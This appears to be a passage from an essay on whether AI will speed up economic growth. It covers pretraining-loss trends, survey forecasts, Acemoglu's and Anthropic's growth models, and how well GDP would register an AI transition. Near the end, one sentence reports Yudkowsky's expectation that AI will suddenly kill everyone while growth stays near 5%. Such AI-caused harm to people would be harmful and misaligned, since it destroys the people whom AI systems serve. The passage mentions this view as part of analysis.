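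In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted one straight line to the pretraining loss of models from the years before a break in February 2026 and another to that of models from the months after it, using data for 13 models in all. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

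The acceleration is large, but most of it probably did not come from automated research. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Fixing the problem would have let the company apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it had not been exploiting.

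If so, the old pace is a misleading baseline because it was unusually slow. The average fall since 2022, based on METR's two lines, is somewhat less than 0.05 a year. The recent pace is three to four times that average and may slow once OpenAI has caught up.

The measure also misses much of the progress before 2026. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though OpenAI trained them almost three years apart. Models improved over those years mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for completing tasks well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his comparison.

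| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The sevenfold figure therefore describes one stage of training rather than AI progress as a whole. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is a better guide to overall progress, though it covers a different company. Anthropic has also published a loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), so outsiders can now compare trends at two leading developers.

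Better data may have contributed more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better models. Automated researchers could also help find and filter data, but they may not be able to replace data that companies have to buy or collect. The test used far less computing power than the leading companies do, so the balance could differ for their models.

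These measurements show that AI research can speed up substantially within a year, and METR's assessment suggests that AI itself is responsible for a good part of the speedup at Anthropic. They don't yet show that λ + φ is above one. The self-improvement model requires each software advance to bring the next one sooner, but a single rise in the rate of progress could come from a one-off gain, such as giving every researcher a capable assistant. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see whether the rate keeps rising after accounting for new chips and staff.

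Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a large number of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A mathematician can check a proof without training a new model, so limits on computing power and parallel work could slow AI research even if AI becomes as good at having ideas there as it is in mathematics.

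### From faster AI research to world output

Faster AI research lets machines do a given job sooner, but it does not by itself make that job a larger part of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's example, automating all cognitive work raises output by 19%. This adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth if it takes 20 years, and about 1.8 points if AI progresses twice as fast. Weak links could therefore keep GWP growth far below 30% a year even if AI software improved extremely quickly.

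The effect would be much larger if AI also sped up research on robots, energy, medicine and materials, because progress there could remove some of those weak links. This is why the 5% of automation outside software matters in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. The loss figures and METR's study cover only AI companies, so they don't measure that share or the economic loop, which depends on how much AI adds to output and how much of that extra output goes back into research.

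## Forecasts for 2030 and 2050, set against measured growth

Most of the models of machine labour and automated research describe what would happen after a breakthrough, but not when it will come. Other economists have put dates on AI's effects, usually for the United States. Their figures for growth around 2030 range from hardly any change to 15% a year.

### What economists and forecasters expect

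For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Only about 2.5% of the experts invited are in the final sample, so it may not represent their professions well. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to partly correct for this.

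Respondents gave one forecast based on everything they believed, and separate forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

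The table gives the median forecasts for US output growth. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
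| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 2.8% (1.0–5.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The main forecasts are slightly higher than those of most government and private forecasters, who expect about 2% growth up to 2029. But even with rapid AI progress, no group's median forecast is close to the 30% annual growth that usually defines explosive growth. The highest median, 5.3%, would double US output every 13 years. Opinions vary within groups, and a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

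Doubt about how far AI will advance is not the main reason the economists' forecasts are low. Their median forecasts for 2025–2029 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the probabilities above gives 2.5%, so an economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their forecast by less than a percentage point. Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how far AI will advance accounted for 0.3% of it, disagreement about how a given advance would affect growth accounted for 16%, and each economist's own uncertainty accounted for most of the rest.

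The rapid scenario is close to the starting assumption of the machine-labour models, in which machine workers that can be manufactured and cost no more than people should raise growth far above 3.5%. One possible reason for the gap is that the economists expect firms to use AI much less than they could. They thought generative AI would assist 10% of US work hours by 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario.

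The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, describes the reasons economists gave. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, chip supplies and data centres take years to build. An ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Some economists also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

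Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that growth will speed up by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had almost twenty years to adopt the technology. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence against a new growth mode, since sustained growth of 2% a year had no precedent before the industrial era. The economists' forecast for 2050 therefore depends more on lasting obstacles, such as tasks that machines still can't do or that people don't want them to do.

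The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to make major scientific discoveries before 2030, with gains that would outweigh the obstacles. Economists in general also thought AI could add most to growth through research.

The survey form displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the answers towards them. Respondents also finished before most of the AI progress of 2026. A separate panel that answered in February and early March 2026 thought rapid progress more likely, and its economists gave it a median probability of 20% instead of 10%. But even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.0% from 2025 to 2029, so their greater confidence in AI had not led them to expect an economic takeoff.

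### How Daron Acemoglu gets less than 0.1 points a year

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated AI's effect from individual tasks in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 that says how a cost saving in one part of the economy affects the total. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's spending and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.1%. The gain from AI is therefore roughly

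share of tasks that AI improves × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that current AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with AI assistants suggested a 27% saving on labour, which makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives an estimated 0.66% increase in total factor productivity after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year gain to about 0.5% to allow for later uses of AI being harder than the ones researchers had tested.

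Output should rise somewhat more than TFP, because higher productivity also leads firms to invest more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts the estimate into 0.12 percentage points of extra output growth a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) and got a central estimate of about 0.7 points a year, ten times as large. They assumed that AI could affect more tasks and that falling costs would make it profitable to use in more of them. With Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4%, a gain of 0.7 points a year for ten years would require AI to improve nearly half of all tasks. If the saving were twice as large, a quarter would be enough.

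The two estimates therefore differ because of their inputs, and Acemoglu's are out of date. His figure for savings comes from experiments with the chat assistants of 2023, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. AI agents can now complete software jobs that would take a person a day or more. But the calculation depends on how much AI is used profitably rather than on what it can do, and firms have changed more slowly than the technology.

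The method also can't forecast a new growth mode, because it adds up a one-time rise in productivity and spreads it over ten years, after which growth returns to its old rate. Karger and colleagues note that Aghion and Bunel expect even their larger gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's economists extended this method in September 2026. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy in 2030. They call the results scenarios rather than predictions and assign them no probabilities. Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits commercially if people believe AI will transform the economy.

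The report divides jobs into cognitive ones, such as management, sales and office work, and all others. It assumes AI affects only the cognitive jobs, which 62% of workers hold. Each scenario sets how much work AI can improve, how often people use it for that work, how much cheaper it makes each task, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. The table shows the main assumptions and results, with output in 2025 prices.

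| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can improve | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| US output in 2030 | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Growth over the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
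| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 30% × 40%, or 12%, of workers' tasks. The saving of 36% equals 0.45 on the logarithmic scale that the model uses, and labour receives 60% of income, so TFP rises by about

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3%. Output rises by 8.3% mainly because AI also makes capital more valuable. When machines take over a task, the economy needs more machines, and investors supply them because returns are higher.

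The extreme scenario depends heavily on this extra investment. In the model, capital without AI is worth about 3.5 years of output, and the extreme scenario has 56% more of it by 2030. That would be around $65 trillion of additional capital, most of it built in under four years. Epoch AI estimated that five of the largest American technology companies invested $448 billion in 2025. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than past saving rates would imply. They justify this by noting that computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and that investors around the world can pay for it. With a less generous assumption, output in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%.

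Growth of 15% would also be temporary in this model, because it comes from AI spreading quickly through a limited amount of cognitive work. In 2030, TFP is 13% higher than it would have been without AI. If AI went on to do every cognitive task with the same saving, TFP would be about 30% higher under the model's formula. Even if AI made all cognitive work free, TFP would be only about 2.6 times as high, because people would still do the physical tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The economists stop at 2030 largely because they left out rapid progress in robotics.

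They also leave out most of the feedback from automated research. Better AI raises research spending, but the resulting ideas don't improve AI itself. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. Two of the authors, Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, have built other models in which this feedback leads to explosive growth. They say the research effect here is probably a lower bound.

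Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can enter their own assumptions, lists criticisms from outside economists. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

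The economists also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran each complete set of answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in the final year, close to the substantial scenario. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey, who were asked to forecast growth directly, expected 2.4%.

Part of that gap comes from comparing a final year with a five-year average. Averaged over 2025–2029, growth is about 2.3% in the modest scenario, 3.7% in the substantial one and 8% in the extreme one. The substantial scenario is therefore close to what the survey's respondents expected if AI progress is rapid. But the public's direct forecast still differs by more than a percentage point from the one the model produces using similar people's beliefs about AI. Either people don't think through the consequences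 of what they expect AI to do, or the model leaves out obstacles that they sense.

### What AI has done to output so far

Growth is still within its usual range.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| World output, 2025 | 3.5% |
| World output, 2026 (IMF forecast) | 3.1% |
| US output, 2025 | about 2% |
| US output, average over the five years to 2025 | 2.4% |
| US output per hour, since 2019 | about 2% |
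| US TFP, average over the five years to 2025 | 1.0% |

US output per hour has grown about half a percentage point faster since 2019 than in the dozen years before. AI may explain some of the increase, but the improvement began before generative AI was widely used. Faster growth alone doesn't identify its cause, which is also a problem for Nordhaus's tests of productivity.

These figures can't yet show which scenario is most accurate. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could improve 14% of workers' tasks and that workers used it for those tasks about 10% of the time, so AI was involved in 1.4% of all tasks. By the formula above, that would have raised TFP by a total of 0.3% or 0.4% since 2024, which is smaller than some ordinary revisions to official figures. The three scenarios also hardly differ until after 2027.

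Figures for how many firms use AI only partly show how much work it does. The US Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use it. At 23% of firms, workers used generative AI in their own tasks. But a firm counts as a user whether AI does most of its accounts or writes an occasional email. Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is.

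Evidence from the job market is also mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

### Data centres and imported chips

Building data centres raises GDP before anyone uses them, and economists disagree about how much it contributed to recent US growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, only about 4% of output, accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth at close to zero.

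Much of the disagreement is about imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians calculate it as

consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and cancel out, so US GDP doesn't change. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that goes on imported equipment, only the other $4 billion adds to US output. Counting the whole $10 billion makes the economy look more dependent on AI than it is.

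Subtracting imports still doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Some of the builders, electricity and money would have gone to other projects, so AI's true effect could be smaller. It could also be larger, because rising AI share prices may have encouraged shareholders to spend more.

The problem mostly disappears for gross world product, because one country's imports are another's exports, and the chip counts as output in Taiwan. But a $200 billion rise in worldwide spending on AI equipment and buildings in one year would add less than 0.2 percentage points to world growth, and spending would have to rise by a similar amount every year to keep adding that much. A building boom can raise growth for a few years, but it becomes a new growth mode only if the finished data centres greatly increase what the rest of the economy can produce.

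### How well GDP would measure a transition

Real GDP misses much of the gain from new goods, because statisticians adjust for inflation by comparing the prices of the same goods in two periods. DeLong's allowance for this was about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. AI could increase the missing gains by speeding up the arrival of new goods.

GDP also leaves out most unpaid work. Someone who uses a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300 gets the same help, but GDP falls by $300. For this reason, Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI that people use at home.

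A third problem arises when the output of one product grows enormously while its price collapses. Suppose AI services make up 1% of spending, and then people use ten times as much of them at a twentieth of the old price. Valued at the old prices, total output has risen by 9%. US statisticians instead use chained prices, which update each product's weight as its price changes. By that method output has risen by only about 1.7%, because spending on AI services has halved. The lower figure is usually the better guide to what people gain, since they value the last few uses of a cheap service much less than the first. An explosion in the output of robots or computing could therefore produce a far smaller proportional rise in GDP.

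GDP can also overstate economic gains. It counts a data centre as output when builders finish it, even if the centre never earns back its cost. An arms race could bring very fast growth but do little for living standards.

These problems could hide an extra point or two of growth, which is enough to blur the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. They are much less likely to hide explosive growth from everyone. For growth of 30% to appear as 3%, statisticians would have to miss nearly forty times as much growth as DeLong allows for. That could happen only if almost all the growth were in new or free goods, with few extra factories, houses or power stations.

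Physical measures are therefore a useful check. Karger and colleagues estimated that AI used about 1% of US electricity in 2024. Their economists expected that share to reach 4% by 2030, or 7% with rapid AI progress. An industrial explosion would also require a large rise in total energy use. If energy, steel and machinery output all doubled within a few years while real GDP barely changed, that would be a reason to doubt the GDP figures.

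In more extreme futures, GDP might stop being useful. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of the survey's respondents said it was unclear whether output in space would count towards US GDP, or whether the United States would still exist. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, and in that scenario GDP data would show no sign of the danger beforehand.

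### What to look for by 2030

The next table lists results that would favour each forecast. The rows for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel add their estimates to a baseline of 2% growth in output and 1% growth in TFP. Gordon's row uses an assumed US population growth rate of 0.5% a year.

| Forecast | Average US output growth, 2025–2029 | TFP growth per year | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon's slowdown | about 1.3% | | Output per person grows by 0.8% a year |
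| Acemoglu | about 2.1% | about 1.1% | AI is profitable for around 5% of the economy's tasks by the mid-2030s |
| Anthropic's modest scenario | about 2.3% | 1.2% in the final year | AI does 4% of workers' tasks |
| Economists' main forecast | 2.5% | 1.2% | AI assists 10% of work hours |
| Aghion and Bunel | about 3.2% | about 1.7% | AI is profitable for a quarter to a half of tasks by the mid-2030s |
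| Economists' forecast with rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 2.0% | AI assists 24% of work hours |
| Anthropic's substantial scenario | about 3.7% | 2.3% in the final year | Labour's share of income falls to 56% |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | about 8% | 7.3% in the final year | Labour's share falls to 45%, and unemployment reaches 12% |

By 2030 it should be easy to tell whether anything like the extreme scenario has happened. Output growth alone won't distinguish between neighbouring rows in the top half of the table, because one recession could lower a five-year average by more than the gaps between them. The share of work that AI does, and how much it saves each time, would be better evidence.

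Those measures could also show earlier which scenario is closest. Korinek and colleagues assume that by the start of 2028 AI will be doing about 2% of workers' tasks in their modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. A survey of how often workers used AI for particular tasks could distinguish 2% from 7% long before the difference was clear in GDP.

Even the extreme scenario would show up only faintly in world output at first. The United States produces roughly 15% of world output at purchasing power parity. If it grew by 15% while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would be about 5%, the same as in the postwar boom. Fast growth in output per person in the leading economies would be a much clearer sign of a new growth mode, especially if it continued after spending on data centres had levelled off.
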